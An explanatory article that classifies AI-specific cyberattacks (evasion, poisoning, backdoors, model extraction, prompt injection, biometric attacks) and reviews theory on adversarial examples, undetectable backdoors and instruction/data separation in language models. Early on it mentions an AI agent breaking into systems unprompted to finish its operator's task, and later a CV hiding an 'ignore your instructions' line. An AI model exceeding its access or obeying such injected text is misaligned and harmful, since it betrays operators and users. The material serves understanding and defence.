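# AI-specific attacks in cybersecurity: adversarial, biometric and AI-enabled attacks compared with conventional ones

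## What AI-specific attacks are and how they are classified

An AI-specific attack is an attack on a computer system that exploits what a machine-learning model has learned, the data it learned from, or the answers it gives. It doesn't require an error in the program code. Most cyberattacks are conventional attacks, in which the intruder exploits a coding error, a wrong setting or a stolen password, or tricks an employee into giving access. AI-specific attacks are newer, though *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) dates the first attacks through training data to 2006, against software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms, and to 2008, against a spam filter.

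### Models, vulnerabilities and threat models

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. Training uses examples to adjust the parameters until the model's answers mostly match the correct ones. For a spam filter, the examples are old messages that people have marked as junk or wanted. In deployment, which follows training, the filter takes each new message as input and gives a verdict as output.

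A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use, an exploit is a working way to use it, and a patch is a software change that removes it. Conventional security has public systems for cataloguing and scoring vulnerabilities. In *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy*, Pispa and Halunen (2024) name CVE, which numbers individual vulnerabilities; CWE, which lists the types of weakness behind them; and CVSS, which scores their severity. They found no scheme for AI systems with comparable acceptance.

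Security specialists also sort attacks by the property the attacker breaks. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read something, integrity means that data and programs are not improperly changed, and availability means that users can get the service when they need it. A ransomware gang that encrypts a hospital's files breaks availability; if it copies the files first, it breaks confidentiality too.

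Whether a system is secure depends on the attacker. A threat model states what the attacker wants and knows, and what they can access and do. For a spam filter, a spammer who can only send messages and see which ones arrive is a much weaker attacker than an employee who can edit the training messages, and a defence that stops the spammer may not stop the employee.

The spam filter also shows which attacks count as AI-specific. In an evasion attack, the spammer pads a message with words typical of wanted mail so that the filter lets it through. The padded message is called an adversarial example. In a poisoning attack, the spammer opens many accounts and marks junk as wanted, hoping that the filter will be retrained on the false labels. In model extraction, the spammer sends thousands of test messages and uses the filter's decisions to train a copy of it. In all these cases the filter's code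 runs exactly as written. Someone who logs in with the administrator's password and switches the filter off has also attacked an AI system, but by conventional means.

### AI as target, as tool and as uninstructed agent

"AI attack" is a poor term because it covers at least three situations. AI can be the target, as with the spam filter. It can also be the attacker's tool, as when a fraudster uses a speech model to imitate a director's voice in a call to the accounts department. The victim is then a person, not a model. Finally, an AI agent (a model with tools for browsing, running code or sending messages) can break into a system that nobody told it to touch because doing so helps it complete its operator's task. This last case is hard to fit into a threat model, which starts with what the attacker wants, because nobody told the agent to attack.

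*A Survey on Offensive AI Within Cybersecurity* (2024) has one main part on attacks against AI and another on attacks using AI. This division covers AI as target and as tool, but it has no obvious place for the uninstructed agent. AI can also be both tool and target in the same attack, as when a fraudster makes a face-swapped video with one model and feeds it to a bank's face-recognition model. An attack can therefore be both "AI-enabled", which describes its means (an AI system does part of the attacker's work), and "AI-specific", which describes the weakness it exploits.

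*Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a policy paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, uses "AI attack" only for attacks that target AI, and defines it as the purposeful manipulation of an AI system to make it malfunction. There are two kinds. In an input attack, the adversary changes what goes into a finished system, for example by putting a few pieces of tape on a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. In a poisoning attack, the adversary corrupts the process that creates the system, most directly by corrupting the training data.

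Comiter explains input attacks with a story from the Second World War. Before D-Day, the Allies lined up inflatable tanks across the Channel from Calais. German reconnaissance mistook them for an army because it relied on matching shapes and markings in aerial photographs. A model also matches patterns, but it processes images differently from a person, so a few stray marks or slightly altered pixels can fool it without resembling anything. Comiter adds that such attacks, unlike bugs, cannot currently be fixed, though the definition does not depend on this claim.

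Within weeks, Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, quibbled with the paper's term "AI attack". In Boston Global Forum's *Professor Christo Wilson comments on the report by Belfer Center* (2019), he called the paper "pretty decent" and the problems it described very real. But he wrote that security researchers call these attacks "adversarial learning", so anyone who searches for "AI attack" will miss the academic literature. He recommended his colleague Alina Oprea as the local expert. She later co-wrote the 2025 taxonomy, whose title uses the field's own name, adversarial machine learning.

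The definition's requirement of a malfunction is a more serious limit than its wording, because some attackers want the model to work perfectly. Someone who copies a model by querying it needs correct answers, as does someone trying to find out whether a particular patient's record was in a medical model's training data. Neither is an input attack or a poisoning attack in Comiter's sense, so a classification that covers them has to be based on more than the two places where an attacker can interfere.

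### The NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an edition of the classification by Vassilev and colleagues in March 2025. They limit it to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. They leave attacks on the servers and platforms around a model to older cybersecurity taxonomies, so their distinction is close to the one between AI-specific and conventional attacks.

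They classify an attack along five dimensions:

1. the type of AI system;
2. the stage of the model's life at which the attack takes place;
3. the attacker's goal, in terms of the property to violate;
4. the attacker's capabilities and access;
5. the attacker's knowledge.

The last three together are a threat model in all but name.

The taxonomy separates predictive AI systems, which output a label (such as junk or wanted email) or a number (such as tomorrow's electricity demand), from generative ones, which produce text, images or other content. Many attacks apply to both, but Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the two types because, in generative AI, different organisations often gather the data, train the base model, adapt it and build the application. A weakness in one base model can therefore affect many products, and each application can add its own weaknesses, for instance by connecting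 the model to a company's private documents.

An attack can happen during training or deployment. Poisoning happens during training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters. This is a danger mainly when a supplier delivers a finished model or in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and send their updates to a central server. Evasion and attacks that extract information happen during deployment. A backdoor attack involves both stages. The attacker first plants a behaviour in the model, usually through the training data, and later activates it by putting a chosen trigger into an input. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

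Attackers can target the availability, integrity or privacy of predictive AI. These match the three goals in conventional taxonomies, except that "privacy" replaces "confidentiality". An attacker breaks availability by poisoning so much data that the model becomes useless, or by sending it inputs that take unusual amounts of time and energy to process (an energy-latency attack). An attacker violates integrity by making the model give answers that suit the attacker, through evasion, a backdoor or targeted poisoning, which aims at only a few chosen inputs. Privacy attacks reveal information about the model, as in model extraction, or about its training data. To learn about the training data, an attacker may reconstruct records, find out whether a given record was in the training set (membership inference), or infer a property of the whole set, such as the share of some group in it (property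 inference).

Generative AI adds a fourth attacker goal, misuse. A chatbot's owner trains it to refuse certain requests, and the attacker tries to get around that restriction. Misuse changes the threat model because the attacker may well be an ordinary user with a legitimate account, and the person harmed may have no connection to the system.

The taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities for predictive AI: control of training data, control of the model, control of test data (the inputs after deployment), control of source code, query access, and "label limit". Label limit is a restriction, under which the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels. Poisoning under this restriction is called clean-label poisoning. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds control of resources, such as the web pages, documents or emails that a model reads while it works. This capability is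 used in one of the two forms of prompt injection, an attack in which a language model follows text in its input against the wishes of its operator or user. The attacker types the text into the system in direct prompt injection, and places it in a resource that somebody else's model will read in the indirect form.

An attacker's capabilities also depend on how the developer makes the model available. If a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can alter their own copy, whereas customers of a hosted model normally have only query access.

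Attacks can be classified by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that this is a very strong assumption, but justify it as a way to test systems and defences against the worst case. They also count adaptive attacks as white-box, because the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what ordinary use of the system reveals, and Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. A black-box attacker who successfully extracts a model can gain almost as much knowledge as a white-box attacker, so stealing the model is often a step towards another attack.

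The scheme places some attacks in more than one category, which is probably right. The index for generative AI lists prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, because the same technique can make an assistant useless, biased or dangerous, or make it leak data. The scheme is also inconsistent in places. Under misuse, the diagram of attacks on generative AI includes the circumvention of restrictions by fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset), but the index lists only prompt injection. In June 2025, NIST reported an error on the page of Vassilev and colleagues where the index begins. It is safer to use the index as a list of attack names than as a precise classification.

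Some entries also sit on the border with conventional attacks. The taxonomy classifies a supplier adding malicious code to a model as model poisoning, though for a victim who runs the code, the result is much like an ordinary malware infection. It also classifies recovering a neural network from the electromagnetic signals of the hardware that runs it as model extraction. The target is a model, but the leak is in the hardware and has little to do with the model's learned behaviour.

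### Classification by the attacker's steps and by ranked risk

NIST's scheme suits a researcher who wants to compare attacks. A security team tracking an intruder through a company's network mainly needs to know what the intruder is trying to do now and what is likely to come next. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of threats to AI systems that the American research organisation MITRE keeps up to date, is organised around those questions. Its release 2026.07 groups attack techniques under 16 "tactics", each an aim that an adversary pursues at some point in an operation, such as reconnaissance, initial access, persistence or exfiltration (getting stolen data out).

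Fourteen of the 16 tactics link to a counterpart in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. The two without a counterpart are gaining access to an AI model and staging an AI attack, which includes training a stand-in model and preparing adversarial inputs. In MITRE's classification, an operation against an AI system is therefore mostly like a conventional intrusion, with a few additional steps. The newer catalogue labels each technique with one or more platforms (predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or "enterprise", meaning ordinary company systems) and a level of maturity (feasible, demonstrated or realized).

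Pispa and Halunen point out that one vulnerability may enable several of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue, so anyone who files vulnerabilities by technique must enter the same one several times. They also find the catalogue too detailed to show at a glance which part of a system is weak. Both criticisms seem fair, although they acknowledge that MITRE never meant the catalogue as a list of vulnerabilities.

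OWASP, a community project on software security, publishes shorter lists that rank risks by importance. OWASP (2026) released its current list for applications built on large language models in August 2026. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the first three of the ten entries are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means that an application lets the model do more than its task requires. Lower entries include poisoning, supply-chain risks, unbounded consumption and misinformation, which can occur without an attacker. The entries are headings for a developer's checklist, and they mix attacks with design faults and harmful outcomes.

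According to OWASP, hundreds of experts contributed to the list, and the research behind it drew on thousands of real incidents. The ranking therefore gives some indication of what practitioners encounter and worry about, but it does not measure how often each entry occurs. The list also cross-references NIST, ATLAS and CWE. OWASP (2025) published a separate top ten for agents in December 2025. Its first entry is agent goal hijacking, and FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* gives others that apply only to agents, including memory poisoning and insecure communication between agents.

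### A biometric system and its nine points of attack

Biometric systems recognise people by a physical or behavioural trait, such as a face, a fingerprint or a voice. At enrolment, the system captures the trait and stores a numerical record of it, called the template. At each later use, a sensor captures a new sample, and a signal processor extracts the features that distinguish one person from another as a set of numbers called the probe. A comparator then scores how similar the probe is to the template. A decision component checks the score against a threshold and reports a match or a non-match to the application, which unlocks the phone or opens the account if there is a match. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine users.

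An attacker can interfere anywhere along this chain. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN), in its specification *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), reproduces a diagram with nine points of attack from the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-1. Carta (2025), in *Injection attack*, a talk by the editor of the European specification, labels them as follows, in the order of the diagram:

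1. At the capture device, the attacker shows the sensor a fake or altered trait, such as a mask or a printed photo (a presentation attack).
2. Between the capture device and the signal processor, the attacker replaces the captured sample with another one (a biometric injection attack, which has nothing to do with prompt injection).
3. At the signal processor, the attacker overrides the component, which then delivers whatever features the attacker wants.
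4. Between the signal processor and the comparator, the attacker modifies the probe.
5. At the comparator, the attacker overrides the comparison.
6. In the database, the attacker overwrites or modifies stored data.
7. Between the database and the comparator, the attacker modifies the template on its way to the comparison.
8. Between the comparator and the decision component, the attacker modifies the score.
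9. At the decision component, the attacker overrides the result.

Attacks at points 3 to 9 are conventional. To overwrite a template in a database, an attacker needs write access, which can come from a coding error, a stolen password or a careless administrator, as with any database. The attack doesn't depend on what the face-recognition model has learned. ISO/IEC (2025), the general standard on evaluating the security of biometric systems, similarly classes requirements on databases and communication channels as non-biometric and leaves them out. The exception is a mixed case at points 3 and 5, where an intruder might break in by conventional means and replace the trained model with a copy containing a backdoor, whose behaviour would be AI-specific.

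An attack at point 1 can be AI-specific from start to finish. The attacker uses the sensor as any customer would, and success depends on whether the models behind it classify the fake as a real person. Busch (2024), in *Presentation Attack Detection*, distinguishes impostors, who want to match somebody else's template, from concealers, who want to avoid matching their own, for instance on a watchlist. In NIST's terms, both are integrity violations, and both resemble evasion. The usual defence is a detector that separates genuine presentations from fakes. Laboratories report two error rates for it: APCER, the share of attacks it accepts as genuine, and BPCER, the share of genuine presentations it rejects as attacks.

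A presentation attack is AI-specific only where a trained model extracts the features, makes the comparison or checks for fakes. Busch's examples of fake fingerprints include a technique from 1999, and a good copy can also fool a matcher that uses hand-written rules about ridges instead of a trained model.

Attacks at point 2 are both conventional and AI-specific. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a working draft for an international standard, defines an injection attack by its method and its instrument. The injection attack method gets false data into the stream before feature extraction, for example through software that poses as a webcam. The injection attack instrument is the false data itself, such as a deepfake of the victim's face. The method is conventional because it tampers with a device or a channel, and defenders counter it with conventional measures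 such as checks on the camera. The AI-specific part is the instrument, which must still get past the recognition model and any detector of fakes. If the attacker generates the instrument with AI, the attack is also AI-enabled.

The standards cover only the first two of the nine attack points. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) considers attacks at the capture device (point 1), and the CEN specification and the ISO/IEC draft address point 2. For the other seven, a biometric system relies on the general rules of computer security.

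### The attack classes side by side

NIST's index has no entries for biometric systems, so the last three rows of the table extend its categories to the nine-point diagram. AI-enabled attacks have no separate row because an attacker can use AI as a tool for any class of attack listed.

| Attack class | Target | Stage | Access needed | Property violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Answers of a deployed model | Deployment | Control of an input; often also query access | Integrity |
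| Energy-latency attack | Computing time of a deployed model | Deployment | Query access | Availability |
| Data poisoning | Training data | Training | Control of part of the training data, with or without its labels | Availability or integrity |
| Model poisoning | Parameters of the model | Training, or delivery by a supplier | Control of the model or of updates to it | Availability or integrity |
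| Backdoor | Model's response to a chosen trigger | Planted in training, triggered in deployment | Control of training data, model or source code, and later of an input | Integrity; in generative AI also privacy |
| Model extraction | Parameters or behaviour of the model | Deployment | Query access | Privacy (of the model) |
| Membership inference, property inference, data reconstruction | Information about the training data | Deployment | Query access | Privacy (of the data) |
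| Direct prompt injection | Language model and the restrictions on it | Deployment | Query access | Availability, integrity, privacy or misuse |
| Indirect prompt injection | Language model that reads outside material | Deployment | Control of a resource that the model reads | Availability, integrity or privacy |
| Presentation attack (point 1) | Models behind a biometric sensor | Deployment, at enrolment or recognition | Ordinary use of the sensor | Integrity |
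| Biometric injection attack (point 2) | Data stream behind the sensor, and the models that receive it | Deployment, at enrolment or recognition | Control of the capturing device or the channel | Integrity |
| Tampering at points 3 to 9 (conventional) | Components, channels and stored templates | Deployment | Write access to the system or its channels | Integrity; confidentiality if the attacker also reads templates |

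## Theory: why a system without a coding error can be attacked

An attacker can exploit how an image classifier, a chatbot or a face matcher reaches its answers, even when its code has no error. Classifiers add up the effects of many small changes to an input. Language models receive their instructions and other people's text as a single sequence. Biometric systems accept any sample similar enough to the stored one. Researchers agree on the arithmetic of biometric matching, but they still disagree about why adversarial examples exist and whether language models have to receive instructions and other text together.

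### A formal definition of adversarial examples

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour in each pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. In the examples below, each number ranges from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). Let x be the list, y its correct label and f a classifier for which f(x) = y. An adversarial example is an input x + η with f(x + η) ≠ y, where the change η is so small that the correct label is still y.

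Whether a change is "small" depends on how it is measured. The max norm, ‖η‖∞, is the largest change to any single number in the list. The Euclidean norm, ‖η‖₂, is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. A faint pattern spread over the whole picture is tiny by the max norm but can be large by the Euclidean norm. Tape on a stop sign changes a few pixels a great deal, so it is large by the max norm. The formal definition, which requires a small change, is therefore narrower than the practical one, which also covers a spammer who pads a message with as many innocent words as he likes.

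### The linear explanation and the gradient sign step

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Earlier explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity.

Their argument starts with the simplest classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold:

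score = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker who adds η to the input changes the score by w·η. If he can change each number by at most ε, he raises the score most by choosing η = ε·sign(w), which makes each term wᵢηᵢ as large as possible. The score then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is εmn if m is the mean absolute weight and n the number of inputs.

With 150,528 inputs, a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.01 per input, the shift is 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15. If the classifier converts scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, a shift of 15 can take it from over 99.9% confidence in one class to over 99.9% confidence in the other, even though each input has moved by only one hundredth of its range. The attacker achieves this by choosing the sign of each change so that every term moves the score in the same direction. Random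 noise of the same size has almost no effect because the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. If all the weights have the same size, random signs typically shift the score by about 0.04.

But a shift of 15 helps the attacker only if it exceeds the gap between the scores of ordinary inputs from different classes. If that gap grew as fast as the shift when images got larger, the extra pixels wouldn't make the attack easier.

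A neural network isn't a single weighted sum, but over a short distance it may behave like one. Developers train a network with parameters θ by reducing a cost J(θ, x, y), which is high when the network gives the wrong answer. For a small change,

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓJ

where the gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the cost rises with each input number. The gradient takes the place of w, and the same reasoning gives the attacker's best step:

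η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ)

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs one gradient calculation, which a white-box attacker can do with the same software that trains the network. For a logistic classifier, the approximation is exact. When one such classifier was used to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, the step with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks also failed, which fits the explanation, since their designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier.

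The linear view can also account for transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one model fools another. Models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so changing an input in the same direction misleads them all. Goodfellow and colleagues made examples with a deep network and tested them on two simpler models, one nearly linear and one strongly nonlinear. When the deep network and the nearly linear model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the strongly nonlinear model. The researchers acknowledged that linearity didn't explain every shared mistake.

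*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) later supported part of the argument. It proves that, in many standard networks at initialisation (before any training), the worst-case shift under this linear approximation grows with the square root of the number of inputs. An image with four times as many pixels would therefore be twice as vulnerable.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) makes the most direct objection to the linear hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an image and its gradient sign version should lie in the same linear region of the network. They don't, and the network is less linear in the gradient sign direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the explanation. That seems right for the strict version, in which the network is exactly linear over the whole step. But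 the attack only needs the function to keep rising, which it can do even if it bends many times.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reviews several rival explanations. Tanay and Griffin argued in 2016 that the boundary between classes is tilted, so that it passes close to the data in directions where the data hardly vary. Stutz and colleagues found that adversarial examples also exist among realistic inputs, contrary to the view that models fail only on inputs unlike any real data. A more recent candidate is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so that a change aimed at one concept disturbs others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed in synthetic settings that superposition is enough to create the vulnerability.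 Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, could control robustness in toy models by changing superposition. In a real image network they tested only whether training for robustness affected superposition, so the causal claim is weaker there. They write that there is no consensus on the fundamental mechanism. The linear argument is best taken as one sufficient cause.

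### What randomised smoothing guarantees

A defender who can't remove adversarial examples might at least prove that there are none near a given input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give such a proof for a classifier that takes a vote. It makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most frequent answer. Let p_A be the probability that the original classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then no change with a Euclidean norm below

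R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result of the vote. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, and R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula follows from geometry. An attacker who adds η moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by η. For given probabilities, the change needed to tie the vote is smallest when the boundary between the classes is flat and at right angles to the change. If 90% of the cloud lies on the correct side of such a boundary, the cloud's centre is 1.28 standard deviations from it, so a move of 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64 ties the vote. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

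The proof assumes nothing about the original classifier, so it works for networks of any size. But it covers only small changes. In the linear example, a change of 0.01 in each of 150,528 numbers has a Euclidean norm of about 3.9, six times the certified radius of 0.64. A change of 0.64 spread evenly over the image moves each number by less than half a brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit picture. Rotating the image or putting tape on a sign can easily exceed the radius.

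The certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, so if the vote misreads a stop sign, the certificate applies to the wrong answer. The defender cannot calculate the probabilities exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies per image, with a 0.1% risk of a false certificate, and let the system abstain when the vote was close. An attacker can force abstentions by pushing inputs towards a tie. More noise gives a larger radius but obscures the picture. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the version with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of unaltered images correctly, and the one with σ = 1 only 44%.

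A different kind of noise probably won't extend the guarantee to the max norm. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved for a large class of noise distributions that the certifiable change per input shrinks as the number of inputs grows, and that Gaussian noise is about as good as any other in that class. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, similarly showed that noise that has to protect every possible classifier eventually obscures the content of large images. A method that uses knowledge of a particular classifier could still do better.

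### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable to make a classifier robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that in a simple setting the most accurate classifier can't also be the most robust.

Suppose, for example, that an input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which indicates the right class 90% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features. Each is random with a standard deviation of 1, independent of the others within a class, and has a mean of +0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other. Any one of them is nearly useless, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses the average is right about 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06 toward the other class, a mean of +0.03 becomes −0.03, and the classifier is wrong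 about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 90% of the time with or without the attack. Accuracy above 90% therefore requires using the weak features, which makes the classifier vulnerable to this attack.

*Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) points out that the conflict persists even with infinite data and the best possible classifier. But this assumes that the strong feature is sometimes wrong and that the attacker is allowed to move each weak feature far enough to reverse it.

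Real images may not meet these conditions. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. As a proof of concept, it also builds networks that achieve both on some image datasets. Training may still fail to find such a classifier. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) constructs tasks in which the data contain enough information to learn a robust classifier, but a broad class of efficient algorithms, those that learn from statistical averages over the data, cannot learn one. Nobody knows which situation applies to photographs. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) calls the question in its title ill-posed, because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of change, and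 the exact distribution of real images is unknown. None of these results shows that practical classifiers must remain vulnerable. Experiments are needed to measure how robust they are now.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The discussion so far assumes an honest developer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get whichever decision it wants on any loan application by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount. It can do this however much the bank tests the classifier before using it.

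One construction relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. The company can add a signature check to any finished classifier. A valid signature hidden in the input then overrides the normal answer, and ordinary inputs almost never contain one. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, a basic assumption of cryptography), no efficient test that only queries the altered model can distinguish it from the original. Someone who inspects the parameters might notice the check, however, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it.

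Their other construction, which survives inspection, applies to networks with one hidden layer of random weights, where only the output layer learns from data. The company runs the correct algorithm on the correct data but draws the "random" weights from a distribution with a hidden regularity. Adding the secret key to an input reverses the sign of every feature, and so reverses the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can detect the regularity, even with all the parameters and the training data, if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. Encryption meant to resist quantum computers relies on the same problems.

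This second proof doesn't cover modern networks, which adjust all their layers during training. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the signature version of the backdoor can survive further training, but left open whether this second version can. The second version also exposes the attacker's key, because anyone who sees one input before and after activation can subtract one from the other to recover it.

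Even so, the result undermines the plan of buying a model and then testing it for robustness. Suppose a perfect training method left no adversarial examples. If a dishonest supplier could plant an undetectable backdoor in the trained model, every input would have an adversarial example, and no efficient test would distinguish the backdoored model from the honest one. The bank could instead demand proof that the training was honest, but the proof would have to cover the random numbers as well as the data and code. It could also smooth the classifier, since the smoothing guarantee holds even for a malicious classifier, but only for changes within the radius. A supplier who knows the radius can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

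### Instructions and data in language models

An attacker can carry out prompt injection by writing a sentence, without calculating gradients. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that security professionals misunderstand prompt injection because it resembles SQL injection, an older problem that they know how to solve.

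SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, a website inserts a visitor's text into a command, and the visitor writes that text so that the database reads it as a further command. A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer fixes the command in advance and passes the visitor's text separately, as a value, so the database never interprets it as a command.

David C illustrates prompt injection with a recruitment system that instructs a language model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview. The developer thinks of the CV as data, but the model receives the instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. David C argues that the model has no internal boundary between instructions and data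 that a fix could enforce. Training the model to prioritize its instructions, or marking which text is data, only adds the distinction on top of a technology that lacks it. Filters for suspicious phrases fail because an attacker can reword an order in endless ways.

David C therefore compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The candidate can't schedule interviews, but the recruitment system may be able to. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that developers should limit the damage a confused model can do, mainly through restrictions outside the model.

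Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) tried to turn this argument into a theorem in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The word "write" gets the same embedding in the developer's instructions and in a stranger's email. Putting special markers around the data doesn't reliably separate the two if an attacker can type the markers too. Pant and colleagues show that if the model's internal states for trusted and untrusted text overlap, even the best detector will sometimes confuse them. With equal amounts of both, its error rate is ½(1 − D), where D measures how far the two distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At D = 0.9, the error rate is 5%. They add that training can cover only finitely many of the endless ways to phrase an attack, and conclude that no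 defence inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection.

The conclusion is weaker than the word "impossible" suggests. Good behaviour on finitely many examples doesn't guarantee good behaviour on all the others, but this is true of almost anything a model learns. The last step of the proof counts the missing guarantee as a failure, although it doesn't show that a successful attack exists in each case. The proof also assumes that internal states still overlap once the model has processed a token in context.

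The best reply to David C is to build in the missing distinction between instructions and data. StruQ, a method by Chen and colleagues described in *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026), puts the two in separate channels and trains the model to follow only the instruction channel. This boundary still depends on training, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that attackers can get models to follow their instructions despite such training.

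*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the architecture instead. It labels each token as instruction or data according to where it came from, and rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees by grouping their numbers in pairs and turning each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). "Write" in an email therefore has a different embedding from "write" in an instruction, and no text in the email can change its label. After ordinary training without examples of attacks, the models separated instructions from data much better than models that relied on markers and a written explanation. The average success rate of attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of indirect prompt injection, but only from 45% to 36% on another. The rotation itself clearly mattered, because the models followed injected text almost twice as often when Zverev and colleagues gave it the embeddings of instructions.

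They also found that ordinary models do develop a distinction between instructions and data. After several layers of processing, a simple classifier could reliably tell from a model's internal states which tokens were which. So David C's claim that there is only ever a "next token" goes too far, although nothing forces the model to act on the distinction.

ASIDE doesn't fully close that gap either. A parameterised query makes the database unable to execute the visitor's text, whereas ASIDE gives the model a reliable label and depends on learned behaviour to act on it. Pant and colleagues accept that their impossibility theorem doesn't cover ASIDE, but this doesn't prove ASIDE secure, and some attacks on it still succeed. Zverev and colleagues also limited their work to single exchanges in which each token has a clear role, but an assistant asked to "do what Anna's email says" has to take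 instructions from data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly argues that a more nuanced policy would have to find the instructions inside the data and decide which to follow, and it treats separation as an open research problem, "if attainable". David C's practical advice therefore stands for now, though a future architecture might overturn his claim that the weakness is inherent.

### Thresholds, false matches and faces

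A password must match exactly, but a biometric system has to accept samples that differ somewhat from the template, because light, angle, expression and age all change the image of a face. Some pairs of different people will look more alike than two photographs of the same person, so some errors remain wherever the operator sets the similarity threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts.

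A false-match rate of 1 in 100,000 is safe when one stranger tries once to unlock one phone, but the risk grows with the number of comparisons. Suppose the police search a photograph against a database of 100,000 people, none of whom is the person in the picture. Each comparison avoids a false match with probability 0.99999. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that all of them do is 0.99999^100,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one false match is about 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a false-match rate of about 1 in 10 million, and the stricter threshold would reject more genuine matches. An attacker who can try his own face on 100,000 accounts has the same 63% chance of matching at least one, without making a mask or breaking into anything.

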